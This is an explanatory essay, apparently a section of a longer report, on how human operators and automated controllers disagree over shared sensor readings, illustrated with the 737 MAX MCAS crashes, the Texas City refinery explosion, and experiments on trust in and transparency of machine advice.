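A stronger result comes from *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002), which models a team whose members each see part of the situation. The members all want the same outcome and use the same model of how the world and their sensors behave. They can send each other everything they observe, messages are free, instant and error-free, and nobody forgets anything. Under these conditions, no way of communicating is better than sending every observation to everybody.

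Sharing all observations can't do worse than sending only selected messages, because a member who received everything could work out which messages the others would have sent and act on those alone. The extra information may also allow the team to do better.

Once everybody has the same observations, the team can act as a single decision-maker with all the sensors and controls. Finding the best plan for a partly informed team is NEXP-complete in general. The problem is easier with unlimited communication. It becomes PSPACE-complete, which is still hard but no harder than planning for one partly informed agent.

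The team needs a joint plan as well as shared readings. If the operator and the controller agree that the oil is 5 cm above the target but not on who should correct it, each may close the valve by the 10 percentage points needed. The valve then closes by 20 points and the level falls too far. In Pynadath and Tambe's model, the plan specifies each member's action, so this wouldn't happen.

These conditions are hard to meet. Pynadath and Tambe acknowledge that communication is rarely free in practice, and taking in a thousand sensor values certainly requires time and effort from an operator. The result also doesn't cover parties with different goals, who may have reasons to withhold information or act on it strategically. For the separator, the most doubtful condition is probably the shared model, because the parties would have to agree on how likely each instrument is to be faulty.

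### Two shared readings and a possible fault

The following example uses invented figures. The transmitter reads 0.57 m and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 m. The gauge reads 0.50 m with a standard deviation of 0.02 m. The operator and the controller both receive both readings. If they are sure that the instruments are healthy, they should weight each reading by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation:

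level = (0.57 × 10,000 + 0.50 × 2,500) / 12,500 = 0.556 m

Both now agree on the answer. But a gap of 0.07 m should make them suspect a faulty instrument. The gap between two working instruments has a standard deviation of √(0.01² + 0.02²) = 0.0224 m, so this one is more than three standard deviations wide.

The transmitter might instead be faulty, in which case it could show anything from 0 to 1 m with equal probability. A gap of 0.07 m has a probability density of 0.133 per metre under the normal distribution for healthy instruments, and 1 per metre if the transmitter is faulty. The evidence therefore favours a fault by a factor of 1 / 0.133, or about 7.5, and Bayes' rule multiplies each party's prior odds of a fault by that factor.

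Suppose the controller starts with a 1% probability that the transmitter is faulty, which its designers took from the manufacturer's failure rates. The operator has seen sand foul this transmitter before and starts at 50%. Each party then averages two estimates of the level, weighted by the probability of a fault. The estimate is 0.556 m if the transmitter is healthy and 0.50 m, the gauge reading alone, if it is faulty. Both adjust the valve as in the earlier example, by two percentage points per centimetre from half open.

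| | Controller (1% prior) | Operator (50% prior) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of a fault | 0.0101 | 1 |
| Odds after seeing both readings | 0.076 | 7.5 |
| Probability of a fault | 7% | 88% |
| Estimated level | 0.552 m | 0.507 m |
| Valve opening if the target is 0.50 m | 40% | 49% |
| Valve opening if the target is 0.53 m | 46% | 55% |

Sharing helped a little by narrowing the gap between the operator's and controller's values for the level from 0.07 m to about 0.045 m. But it widened the gap between their probabilities of a fault from 49 to 81 percentage points, so the observation conflict has become an interpretation conflict. With a target of 0.53 m, they also still have an action conflict, because the controller closes the valve while the operator opens it.

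What they should share next depends on where the operator's 50% came from. The economist John Harsanyi, whose view Aumann discusses, held that rational people assign different probabilities only because they have different information. On that view, the operator's experience with sand is another observation, so the controller needs the maintenance records as well as the gauge reading. But if the operator is simply more suspicious of transmitters than the controller is, there are no records of that to share.

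More readings would also reduce the disagreement in this example. Suppose a second pair of readings has the same values as the first, and assume that a faulty transmitter settles on one wrong level, with the usual scatter around it. The evidence for a fault rises to a factor of about 715. The controller's probability of a fault rises to 88% and the operator's to 99.9%, and their estimates of the level are now less than a centimetre apart.

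### When more shared evidence doesn't help

The parties converge there because both trust the gauge. They may not converge if either instrument could be faulty. Suppose both parties put the chance of a fault at one in a thousand, but the operator considers a transmitter fault 99 times as likely as a gauge fault, and the controller's settings imply the reverse. Four pairs of readings, averaging 0.57 m from the transmitter and 0.50 m from the gauge, would be enough to convince both that there is a fault. But the readings are equally probable under either fault, so they don't change either party's 99 to 1 odds on which instrument is faulty. The operator settles on about 0.50 m and the controller on about 0.57 m, roughly where they were before they shared their observations.

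More readings from the same two instruments would never change this, so the parties would still need a separate check, such as flushing the transmitter.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, proved a related result for unlimited evidence. In their model, two people with different priors watch the same endless series of signals to judge which of two states is true. If they know how often each state produces each signal, they eventually agree. However small their uncertainty about those frequencies, it can take a form that leaves them with substantially different beliefs for ever, even though each is nearly certain of learning the truth.

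This happens only with some kinds of uncertainty. In Acemoglu and colleagues' main example, agreement is fragile if the probability given to extreme frequencies shrinks slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and robust if it shrinks fast, as in a normal distribution. Whether an operator and a controller would eventually agree may therefore depend on how likely each considers a badly misleading sensor to be, and routine readings provide little evidence about that. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of one, but if the inspectors found residue everywhere in the country, they would start to doubt their measurements.

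In the separator example, both parties became more suspicious of the transmitter. But the same evidence can also move two rational people in opposite directions, as Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. This happens only if the two hold different beliefs about another factor that affects the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, two doctors see the same high cholesterol result, which points to one disease if the patient's blood sugar is low and to another if it is high. The doctors hold different beliefs about the blood sugar, so each becomes surer of a different diagnosis.

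Control valves can produce the same pattern, in which a shared observation creates disagreement. A full signal drives some valves open and others shut. Say the operator and the controller both start with a 50% probability that a valve is open, and then both receive a reading that its signal is at 100%. If the operator is 90% sure that a full signal opens this valve, their probability rises to 90%. If the controller's settings give a 90% probability that a full signal shuts it, the controller's probability falls to 10%.

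Jern and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people tended to revise their beliefs in the directions their analysis predicted, so the effect is not only theoretical. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, in standard Bayesian models, your present opinion must match your best estimate of your future rational opinion. So the two doctors can rationally move apart, but neither could have predicted which way their own opinion would go. If operators reliably became more distrustful of a controller every time they saw its readings, that would be irrational under these models.

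### Counting the same evidence twice

A listener can't tell from an estimate alone how much evidence it is based on. Aumann gives the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to have any value. Someone who has seen one toss land heads should give a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss, and so should someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. A listener who hears only "2/3" doesn't know how much weight to give it.

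The listener also doesn't know whether the estimate rests on evidence they already have. Suppose the operator has typed the gauge reading into the controller, which combines it with the transmitter's and displays 0.556 m, with a standard deviation of 0.0089 m. If the operator doesn't realise that the displayed value already includes the gauge reading and averages the two, the result is 0.547 m, with an apparent standard deviation of 0.0082 m. Counting the gauge reading twice pulls the estimate towards it and makes the estimate look more precise without adding information.

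Repeated exchanges make this worse. If both parties start from the same transmitter reading of 0.57 m, and each treats the other's estimate as independent, every exchange doubles the apparent precision. After four exchanges the standard deviation appears to have fallen from 0.01 m to 0.0025 m, though nobody has taken a second reading. The parties agree throughout, and if the transmitter is wrong, they have only become more confident in a wrong value. Economists call this false assumption of independence "correlation neglect". Kong and Schoenebeck point out that it is built into a popular model of how opinions spread, in which people repeatedly average their views with their neighbours'.

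A perfect Bayesian would allow for the overlap but couldn't remove it entirely. In another example from the review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Somebody flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both give a 90% chance that the coin favours heads.

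Abigail and Benjamin's combined probability should be 90% if they saw the same flip and 99% if they saw different flips. If Abigail tells Benjamin only that her probability is 90%, the best he can do is compromise at 94%. If she also told him which flip she saw, he would know whether to stay at 90% or go to 99%. Similarly, a controller's display could list the readings that went into its estimate, so that the separator's operator would know whether they were the same ones the operator had seen.

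## What happens when one of the shared sources is wrong?

The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019 had no list of the readings used by their automated controller, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like older 737s. It tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. A wing loses lift, or stalls, if this angle gets too large. Each aircraft had two sensors for the angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight. In both accidents it used the left sensor, which was faulty.

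### A faulty reading the crew could not see

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Engineers had replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor the day before, but a workshop had miscalibrated the replacement during an earlier repair, and it read about 21° higher than the right one. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude, so those readings differed too. Seconds after take-off, the captain's display showed 164 knots and the first officer's showed 173. Half a minute later, the displays showed altitudes of 340 and 570 feet. The pilots received warning messages about both differences, and the captain's control column shook for most of the flight to warn of an imminent stall.

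The crew could therefore see several effects of the bad sensor, but not its reading. They also didn't know about MCAS, which was not in their manual or training.

A message reading "AOA DISAGREE" should have appeared once the two sensors differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), this message should have been standard on every MAX, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. About 20% of airlines had chosen the gauge, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 but planned to wait until a 2020 software update to fix it, because it did not consider the message necessary for safety. Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, describe the message as optional, which seems to confuse it with the gauge.

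The message alone probably would not have saved Flight 610. Its procedure gave the crew nothing to do and warned only that airspeed and altitude might be wrong, which they already knew. The message might have been more useful the night before, when another crew flew the same aircraft to Jakarta with the same fault. That crew stopped MCAS by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. After landing, they reported the airspeed and altitude differences, but not the stall warning or that they had switched off the motor. The engineers flushed an air-pressure unit, cleaned a connector and released the aircraft. A message about the angle of attack would probably have led them to the sensor.

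The pilots of Flight 610 looked for another source by asking the air traffic controller what altitude the radar showed. He answered 900 feet, while their own displays showed 790 and 1,040 feet. But the radar screen shows whatever altitude the aircraft's transponder transmits, so his answer came from the aircraft's own data.

MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, so it began pushing the nose down once the flaps were up. The captain reversed each push with a thumb switch, which also reset MCAS. Five seconds later it could push again, because the sensor still showed a high angle. This cycle happened more than 20 times.

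*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues) explains why a pilot would have found this behaviour unpredictable. Pulling back on the control column stops other automatic systems from moving the tail nose-down, but Boeing had disabled that cut-off while MCAS was active. The pilots might not know which system was moving the tail, so they might not have been able to predict whether pulling back would stop it. The captain never said how much he was using the thumb switch. When he handed over control, the first officer used the switch too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea a minute later, killing all 189 people on board.

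The FAA responded with an emergency directive that required crews to follow a revised procedure if the tail moved uncontrollably. This gave pilots more information, but MCAS still relied on one sensor. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed shortly after take-off. Its reading reached 74.5°, while the right sensor's never exceeded 15.3°.

In Jafarli and Al-Douri's account, the captain countered the first MCAS push for only two seconds, which was too little, and the second for nine. The crew then switched off the electric motor at the first officer's suggestion, so the third MCAS command had no effect. But they had left the automatic throttle on, and the aircraft was now flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail's manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on and briefly raised the nose, but MCAS activated a fourth time.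 The aircraft went into a dive from which they could not recover, and all 157 people on board died. The crew had found the right switches, but knowing how to stop the controller was not enough to save the aircraft.

On both flights, the right sensor's reading was available on board and would have exposed the fault. MCAS did not use it, and neither crew had a display that compared it with the left sensor's.

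The redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and does not act if their readings differ by more than 5.5°. It can push the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it must leave the pilots enough control to raise the nose with the column alone. The disagreement message now works on every MAX, with or without the gauge. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the 2018 emergency directive and required the redesign.

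With two sensors, the new software can detect that one is faulty but not which one, so the safe response is to stop acting. A December 2022 US law requires an additional "synthetic" angle of attack, which a computer estimates from other measurements. Airlines must add it to aircraft already in service within three years of the certification of the largest model, the 737 MAX 10.

### A wrong reading that everybody shared

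At BP's Texas City refinery, the operators and the control system had the same wrong reading, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. On 23 March 2005, operators overfilled a 52-metre distillation tower while starting it up. Liquid escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives the level transmitter's readings and the true levels, which investigators calculated afterwards.

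| Time | Transmitter's reading | Level it implied | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 am | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 am | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 pm | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 pm | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The level transmitter covered only about 1.5 metres near the bottom of the tower. It measured level by the buoyancy of a submerged part, so once liquid fully covered that part, the reading depended on the liquid's density. A furnace was heating the liquid and making it less dense, so the reading fell even as the tower filled. Technicians had not calibrated the transmitter for the liquid's actual density at that temperature. The control board operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false trend looked normal to him.

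He had two other ways to check the level, and neither worked. Dark residue had made the sight glass, a window onto the liquid, unreadable for years, so he didn't ask anybody to look at it. A separate high-level alarm had jammed, and he took its silence as confirmation that the level was falling. The alarm should have sounded at about 78%, and the transmitter had shown 97% when he restarted the tower that morning, so the silence actually contradicted the transmitter. But the operators did not know the alarm's setting, so they could not recognise the contradiction.

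The flow meters gave better evidence. At 10:10 am, 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower, and the display showed 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was also false, since probably nothing was leaving. But even from these figures, the operators could have worked out that the unit would gain about 2,000 barrels in three hours, which is hard to reconcile with a falling level. The two flows were on different screens, and the control system did not calculate the difference.

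The false level was only one of the causes. The operator had closed the valve that drained the tower because he thought he had been told not to send the liquid to storage. The written procedure called for automatic control of that valve, with a target level of 50%. The transmitter read far above 50% all morning, so an automatic controller would probably have opened the valve even with the wrong level. It would then have been draining a tower that the operator wanted to keep full, and that conflict might have made him ask why.

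An attacker who falsifies process data before it reaches the control system can have the same effect as the faulty transmitter, because the operator and the controller then see the same false values.

### When the sources openly conflict

Even when people can see that two sources disagree, they have to decide which one to believe. The 737 has separate instruments for the captain and the first officer, and Barshi and colleagues point out that the crew must work out which side has failed. The pilots of Flight 610 could do this for airspeed, because the aircraft also carries standby instruments with their own pressure probe. A checklist for unreliable airspeed could have helped them find the good display. The first officer took more than a minute to find the checklist after the captain asked for it, and there is no evidence that the pilots finished it.

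*An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* asked 108 airline, corporate and private pilots about information conflicts they had experienced. The most common conflicts concerned weather, typically between a certified panel instrument and an uncertified tablet app. Most pilots trusted the certified source. They considered it accurate, reliable and up to date, and they knew more about it. They also acted on it, partly because their training and the rules required them to, and partly because it showed the more dangerous situation.

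These are sensible reasons, but the survey relied on pilots' memories and did not test whether the source they chose was right. Certification would not have helped the pilots of Flight 610 choose between their conflicting displays, because both were certified. Acting on the more dangerous reading is safe only if the response is harmless when that reading is false. Flying around a storm that isn't there uses some extra fuel, but on the 737 MAX the more dangerous reading was a false indication of a stall, and MCAS crashed two aircraft by responding to it.

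Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt (2021), in *Recommended Training Practices to Prepare Pilots to Cope With Information Conflicts*, drew on the same survey, a simulator study of 36 Boeing 737 pilots and a review of earlier research. In the research they reviewed, conflicting information made decisions slower and less accurate. Mosier and colleagues found in 2007 that pilots who met conflicts cross-checked more but were often less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence can be reasonable when two readings are incompatible. In other experiments, people facing a conflict tended to choose action over waiting. In the separator, an operator might move a valve when it would be better to check the transmitter first.

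Chen and Li found in 2015 that people responded to missing information much as they responded to information that agreed with everything else. The operator at Texas City made this mistake when his alarm stayed silent. The absence of an "AOA DISAGREE" message could have misled pilots in the same way if they had assumed that the message worked. Carroll and colleagues suggest that pilots instead imagine that the missing source contradicts the others and consider what they would do then.

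They also recommend teaching pilots how each source gets its data. For example, a cockpit display may show rain to the left of the route and clear air ahead, while the pilot sees darker cloud ahead. The display shows radar data that may be several minutes old, so the rain could now be directly ahead. A pilot who knows about the delay can explain the conflict instead of guessing. This kind of knowledge would also have helped at Texas City, where the alarm's setting was enough to show that something had failed.

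### Why two sources can detect a fault and three can locate it

A second source is useful mainly because its reading can differ from the first. But if the separator's transmitter reads 0.70 m and its gauge reads 0.50 m, the difference does not show which is wrong, and averaging them gives 0.60 m, which matches neither reading. If a third instrument reads 0.51 m, the operator and the controller can use the middle value, 0.51 m, and suspect the transmitter, a method engineers call voting.

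Suppose that each instrument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that the faults are independent. The chance that at least two of the three are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Voting therefore reduces the chance of using a wrong level from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. The real figure should be lower, because two faulty instruments make the result wrong only if they are wrong in the same direction. If one reads too high and the other too low, the correct reading is the middle one.

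A common-mode fault, which corrupts several sources together, removes most of this benefit. Suppose that a tenth of each instrument's faults are common to all three. The chance of a wrong vote becomes roughly

0.1 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0012

This is about four times as high as before. Adding a fourth or fifth instrument with the same weakness could not bring it below 0.001, because the common fault would affect those too. Comparing two instruments would not reveal the fault either, since both readings would move together.

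Three identical pressure transmitters would all read low if the separator's oil were lighter than the engineers had assumed. The gauge glass doesn't depend on that assumption because it shows the liquid surface directly, so it may be a more useful second source than another transmitter, even though it is less precise. A second operator reading the same screen is not an independent source, and neither was the air traffic controller who read the aircraft's own altitude data back to the crew of Flight 610.

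Different kinds of instrument can still fail for the same reason. At Texas City, the transmitter had the wrong calibration, the tower's high-level alarm had worn parts and the sight glass was dirty. A second high-level alarm, on the drum that caught the escaping liquid, had a damaged float. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributed the instrument failures to poor maintenance and testing. The day before the explosion, a supervisor had told technicians to stop checking the alarms because there wasn't time to finish before the start-up. An engineer who treated the four failures as independent would have badly underestimated the chance of all four occurring together.

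### Comparing readings before combining them

A person's reading is much less useful as a check on the sensor if the controller merges it into an estimate before anybody compares the two. In the earlier calculation, the transmitter read 0.57 m and the gauge 0.50 m, and the controller combined them into an estimate of 0.556 m. The 7 cm difference was 3.1 times the standard deviation expected when both instruments work properly, so an alarm set to sound when the readings differed by three standard deviations would have sounded.

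Now suppose that the controller keeps only the estimate. It differs from the transmitter's reading by just 1.4 cm, which looks unremarkable. It differs from the gauge by 5.6 cm, but that comparison is misleading as well. If the operator treats the estimate and the gauge as independent, the expected standard deviation of the difference is

√(0.02² + 0.0089²) ≈ 0.022 m

The gap is then only about 2.6 standard deviations, so the same alarm would not sound. An operator arriving for the next shift may see only 0.556 m, apparently accurate to within a centimetre or so, with no sign that the two instruments that produced it disagreed.

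The controller can avoid this by storing both readings, checking the difference between them, and combining them only if they are close enough. The redesigned MCAS also compares its sensors before acting on either one. In a plant, also showing the difference on the operator's screen would let a person investigate a disagreement that the software could not resolve.

The order in which the operator sees the readings probably matters too. Carroll and colleagues list anchoring, the tendency to give most weight to the first information received, among the biases pilots should learn about. An operator who already knows that the transmitter shows 0.57 m may read a murky gauge glass as closer to 0.57 m than it is. Entering the gauge reading before looking at the transmitter's would help keep the two readings independent.

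## Do people disagree less with a controller when they can see its readings?

People tend to agree with a machine more often when they can see the information behind its advice, mainly because they accept more of its correct advice. The evidence that they also reject more of its wrong advice is weaker. In most of the experiments, the machine only recommends an action and a person decides, so "disagreement" means refusing a recommendation rather than competing with the machine for control of equipment.

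### Seeing the observations before the verdict

The Mars landing experiment tests shared observations fairly directly, and it has two versions. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2022) reports the first, in which 90 people recruited online were divided into six groups. Two groups saw only the charts of the proposed trajectory. The other four saw the observations first, and two of those also had to answer questions about them, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Half of the six groups also had to rate every chart as good, bad or "maybe", which made no significant difference to agreement.

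Every participant judged ten landings. For each one, they first decided whether to go ahead, then saw the computer's assessment of the trajectory and made a final decision. In this version, the computer was always right.

Before the computer gave its verdict, participants who had seen the observations reached the same conclusion as the computer in 80% to 95% of cases, compared with roughly 60% to 85% for those who hadn't. After the verdict, average agreement was about 90% whether or not people had seen the observations. Those who hadn't seen them changed their minds more often to match the computer. The computer never made a mistake, so the experiment couldn't show whether either group would have resisted a wrong verdict.

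For the second version of the experiment, Srivastava and colleagues recruited another 90 people and made the computer's verdict right in only 60% of cases. The verdict was wrong in particular weather conditions, which the researchers did not disclose. Among people who had seen the observations, final agreement with the verdict rose towards 100% when it was right and fell towards 40% when it was wrong.

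Only the fall in agreement with wrong verdicts is well supported (*p* = 0.0006). The observations' effect on final agreement across all verdicts was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), and the researchers describe the rise in agreement with right verdicts only as a trend. If they had analyzed only total agreement, they would have missed the most useful result, that people disagreed more when they had good reason to.

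Even so, people who had seen the observations accepted about four in ten wrong verdicts. Mistakes were also relatively easy to spot in this task, because it had no time limit and the researchers chose errors that beginners could detect.

A bigger problem is that the groups who saw the observations also received the computer's assessment of the conditions as safe or risky before they looked at the trajectory. This assessment was always correct, even in the second version. These groups may have rejected bad trajectories because they understood the weather, or because the computer had already told them the conditions were risky. An experiment on shared readings would need another group that saw the observations without the assessment.

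The participants also rated their trust in the computer. In the second version, seeing the observations had no significant effect on these ratings, although it clearly reduced how often participants accepted wrong verdicts. Trust ratings alone would not have shown this reduction. Participants who saw the observations also reported more effort and mental demand.

### A model of what a machine should show

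Many experiments on this question follow the three-level model mentioned earlier, which Chen, Procci and colleagues developed for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). The first level covers a machine's goals and actions, the second its reasoning, and the third its predictions, along with the chance of success and any uncertainty.

For the separator, the three levels might be "closing the inlet to 40%", "because the oil is above its target" and "the level should be normal in ten minutes". None of these statements includes the transmitter's reading.

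The levels are based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but they don't have to build on each other. In an emergency, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected result.

Chen and colleagues wanted transparency to help people accept a machine's advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They did not expect it to increase trust in general, because seeing more of how an unreliable machine works should make people trust it less. The model also allows for a less obvious failure, in which a person rightly overrules the machine but then makes the wrong adjustment. For instance, an operator might correctly refuse to close the separator's inlet and then open it too far. This can't happen in experiments with only two options, such as landing or aborting, so those experiments probably make overruling a machine look easier than it is.

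*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three programmes of experiments based on the model. In the first, participants watched for threats while monitoring a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. The basic display showed what the robot had detected nearby and its estimate of what its human teammates were doing. When the display also showed the robot's reasons and predictions, participants understood and predicted its behaviour better and trusted it more, with no increase in workload. Showing the robot's uncertainty as well brought no further benefit.

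Those results concern awareness and trust, not disagreement. Better awareness may well lead to better decisions. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, but that count doesn't show how often studies found no such link.

The second programme did examine whether people accepted recommendations too easily. A planning system called RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. It gave no reason, a reason such as "dense fog ahead", or a reason with the age of the report, such as one hour. In one experiment, participants had information about their original route but not about the proposed one. Giving the reason alone made them less complacent about the recommendations and improved their choice of route, but adding the age of the report cancelled the benefit.

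A pilot needs to know how old a radar picture is when it conflicts with the view from the cockpit, so this result is surprising at first. The researchers thought the age of a report was too ambiguous to help, because participants had to work out for themselves what an hour-old fog report implied about the fog now.

Participants in a second RoboLeader experiment had information about both routes. RoboLeader's reasons no longer clearly helped them, and seemed to harm the performance of those whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency. Perhaps a machine's reasons are most useful to people who lack observations of their own.

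The third programme produced the best results. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, students chose between plans that a computer proposed for defending a base with several uncrewed vehicles. They were best at accepting the computer's correct advice and rejecting its incorrect advice when they saw all three levels, and this didn't take them longer or increase their workload. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display. People again performed best with the most information, but this time they took longer to respond.

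### When people can see what the machine missed

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, 2024) used a similar task to study wrong advice in more detail. On each of 200 missions, 131 students picked the better of two uncrewed vehicles, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Symbols on a map marked conditions along the route, such as rain, that would help or hinder a vehicle. A computer recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked a relevant symbol, miscalculated its effect, or both.

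The students could see the map on every mission. On half the missions, a graph also showed which symbols the computer had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If the computer had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. The students could discover this observation conflict by comparing the map with the graph, much as an operator could compare a gauge glass with a transmitter.

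The table gives the results for the 64 students who saw no other information about the computer. The last two rows are calculated from the first two and exclude missions on which a student ran out of time.

| | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| All advice accepted | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Right vehicle chosen | 81.8% | 86.5% |

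The graph made the students more accurate, but almost all the improvement came from accepting correct advice. They still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice, even though the display contained the evidence against it.

The third row also shows why overall agreement is a poor measure of judgement. With the graph, the students rejected 9% of the correct advice and accepted 27% of the wrong advice. Because the computer was right 75% of the time, these mistakes balanced, and the students accepted 75% of the advice, the same share as if they had judged all of it correctly.

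The researchers concluded that the graph helped students tell right advice from wrong. They measured this with a statistic from signal detection theory,

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of correct advice accepted, *F* is the share of wrong advice accepted, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination. The average rose from 1.79 to 2.18. But *d*′ can rise because *H* goes up while *F* stays the same, which is what happened here.

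A second statistic, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], measures bias, and a more negative value means a stronger tendency to agree. It fell from −0.23 to −0.40. The graph helped students to discriminate but also made them readier to agree, and for wrong advice the two effects cancelled out. Based on the averages in the table, if their discrimination had improved and their bias had stayed the same, students would have rejected about 77% of wrong advice, up from 72%.

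Some evidence also suggests that the computer led students into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. They chose the right vehicle on 84% of 20 practice missions without its help, but on only about 72% of missions where it gave wrong advice. This comparison is rough because the practice missions may not have been equally difficult. Still, it fits the definition of over-reliance, which is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong and the person could have done better. Without the graph, students were no more accurate overall than when they had worked alone.

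### How general the pattern is

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments from their laboratory that used the same or a very similar task. More information led people to accept correct advice more often, but not to reject wrong advice more often, and it increased their bias towards agreeing. People also made correct decisions faster, perceived less workload and reported more trust.

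The lower workload contrasts with the Mars experiments, where participants put in more effort when they had more information. This is likely because the students had less arithmetic to do with the graph, while the Mars participants had extra screens to read.

Other experiments have had worse results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more information made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling it from correct advice.

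Reviews of the wider literature also differ on whether transparency improves performance. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) report in *Transparent systems, opaque results* that a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. The meta-analysis also found that transparency increased situation awareness and dependence on the machine. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

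An average may not be very informative here, because Sargent and colleagues' analysis included displays of raw data, displays of the machine's confidence, and instructions about how its algorithm works. A plant engineer deciding whether to show operators a transmitter reading needs to know the effect of displaying raw data, and the other two could have quite different effects.

### Readings, recommendations and confidence

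People who examine a machine's information too little might examine it more if they saw it without a recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) tested this in another vehicle-selection task by varying the information and the recommendations separately. Participants received no extra information, a medium amount or a lot, and each worked both with and without recommendations. Both the information and the recommendations were sometimes wrong.

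When people had no recommendation, they scrutinised the information more and were better at judging whether it was accurate. But they made faster and more accurate choices when they had one. Extra information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. In the separator, an operator who saw only the two level readings might therefore be more likely to notice a faulty transmitter, but worse at choosing a valve position.

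The machine can also report its confidence. Tatasciore gave 67 of the 131 students this information with each recommendation. Advice marked "highly confident" was right 90% of the time, and advice marked "somewhat confident" 60% of the time.

The students did use these labels. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice when the computer was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. But they also accepted less of the correct advice when the computer was less confident (87%, compared with 91% when it was highly confident). Overall, they did no better than the students who saw no confidence labels.

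The students could not have used the label to decide when to refuse advice. Even advice that is right only 60% of the time is more likely to be right than wrong, so a student who knew nothing else should have accepted it. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots deciding how to respond to ice on an aircraft received low-confidence advice that was right only 25% of the time. Confidence information made them less likely to follow wrong advice, and some reported rejecting everything marked as low confidence. That was a good strategy, although it also meant rejecting the 25% that was correct.

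Pharmer and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people a computer's confidence ratings in a simulated ship navigation task. The computer advised 56 students which way to turn to avoid a collision. Students who saw its confidence ratings accepted 76% of its correct advice and 61% of its wrong advice, compared with 75% and 51% for those who didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the larger one was an increase in accepting wrong advice.

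The ratings in that experiment were not very informative, which may be why they didn't help. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the actual accuracy of the advice ranged from 59% on the hardest problems to 100% on the easiest. A student who saw 67% on one problem and 77% on the next would have had little idea how much the risk of wrong advice had changed.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, explaining the machine's rules in advance had more encouraging results. The researchers told 72 students that the computer took account of collision regulations, which favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. Acceptance of correct advice to turn left was 61%, compared with 48% in a previous study without the explanation, while acceptance of wrong advice was 68%, compared with 85%.

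Designers would want this kind of selective disagreement, but the comparison is between two separate studies. The computer's algorithm also changed between them, because the earlier version did not account for the regulations. In addition, each student received wrong advice only four times.

Explanations can also increase people's confidence without making them more accurate. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

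The participants in that experiment disagreed with the AI too often. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so they would probably have done much better by accepting every answer. Reducing disagreement would have helped there, but it would have done harm in the cases where Tatasciore's students accepted wrong advice.

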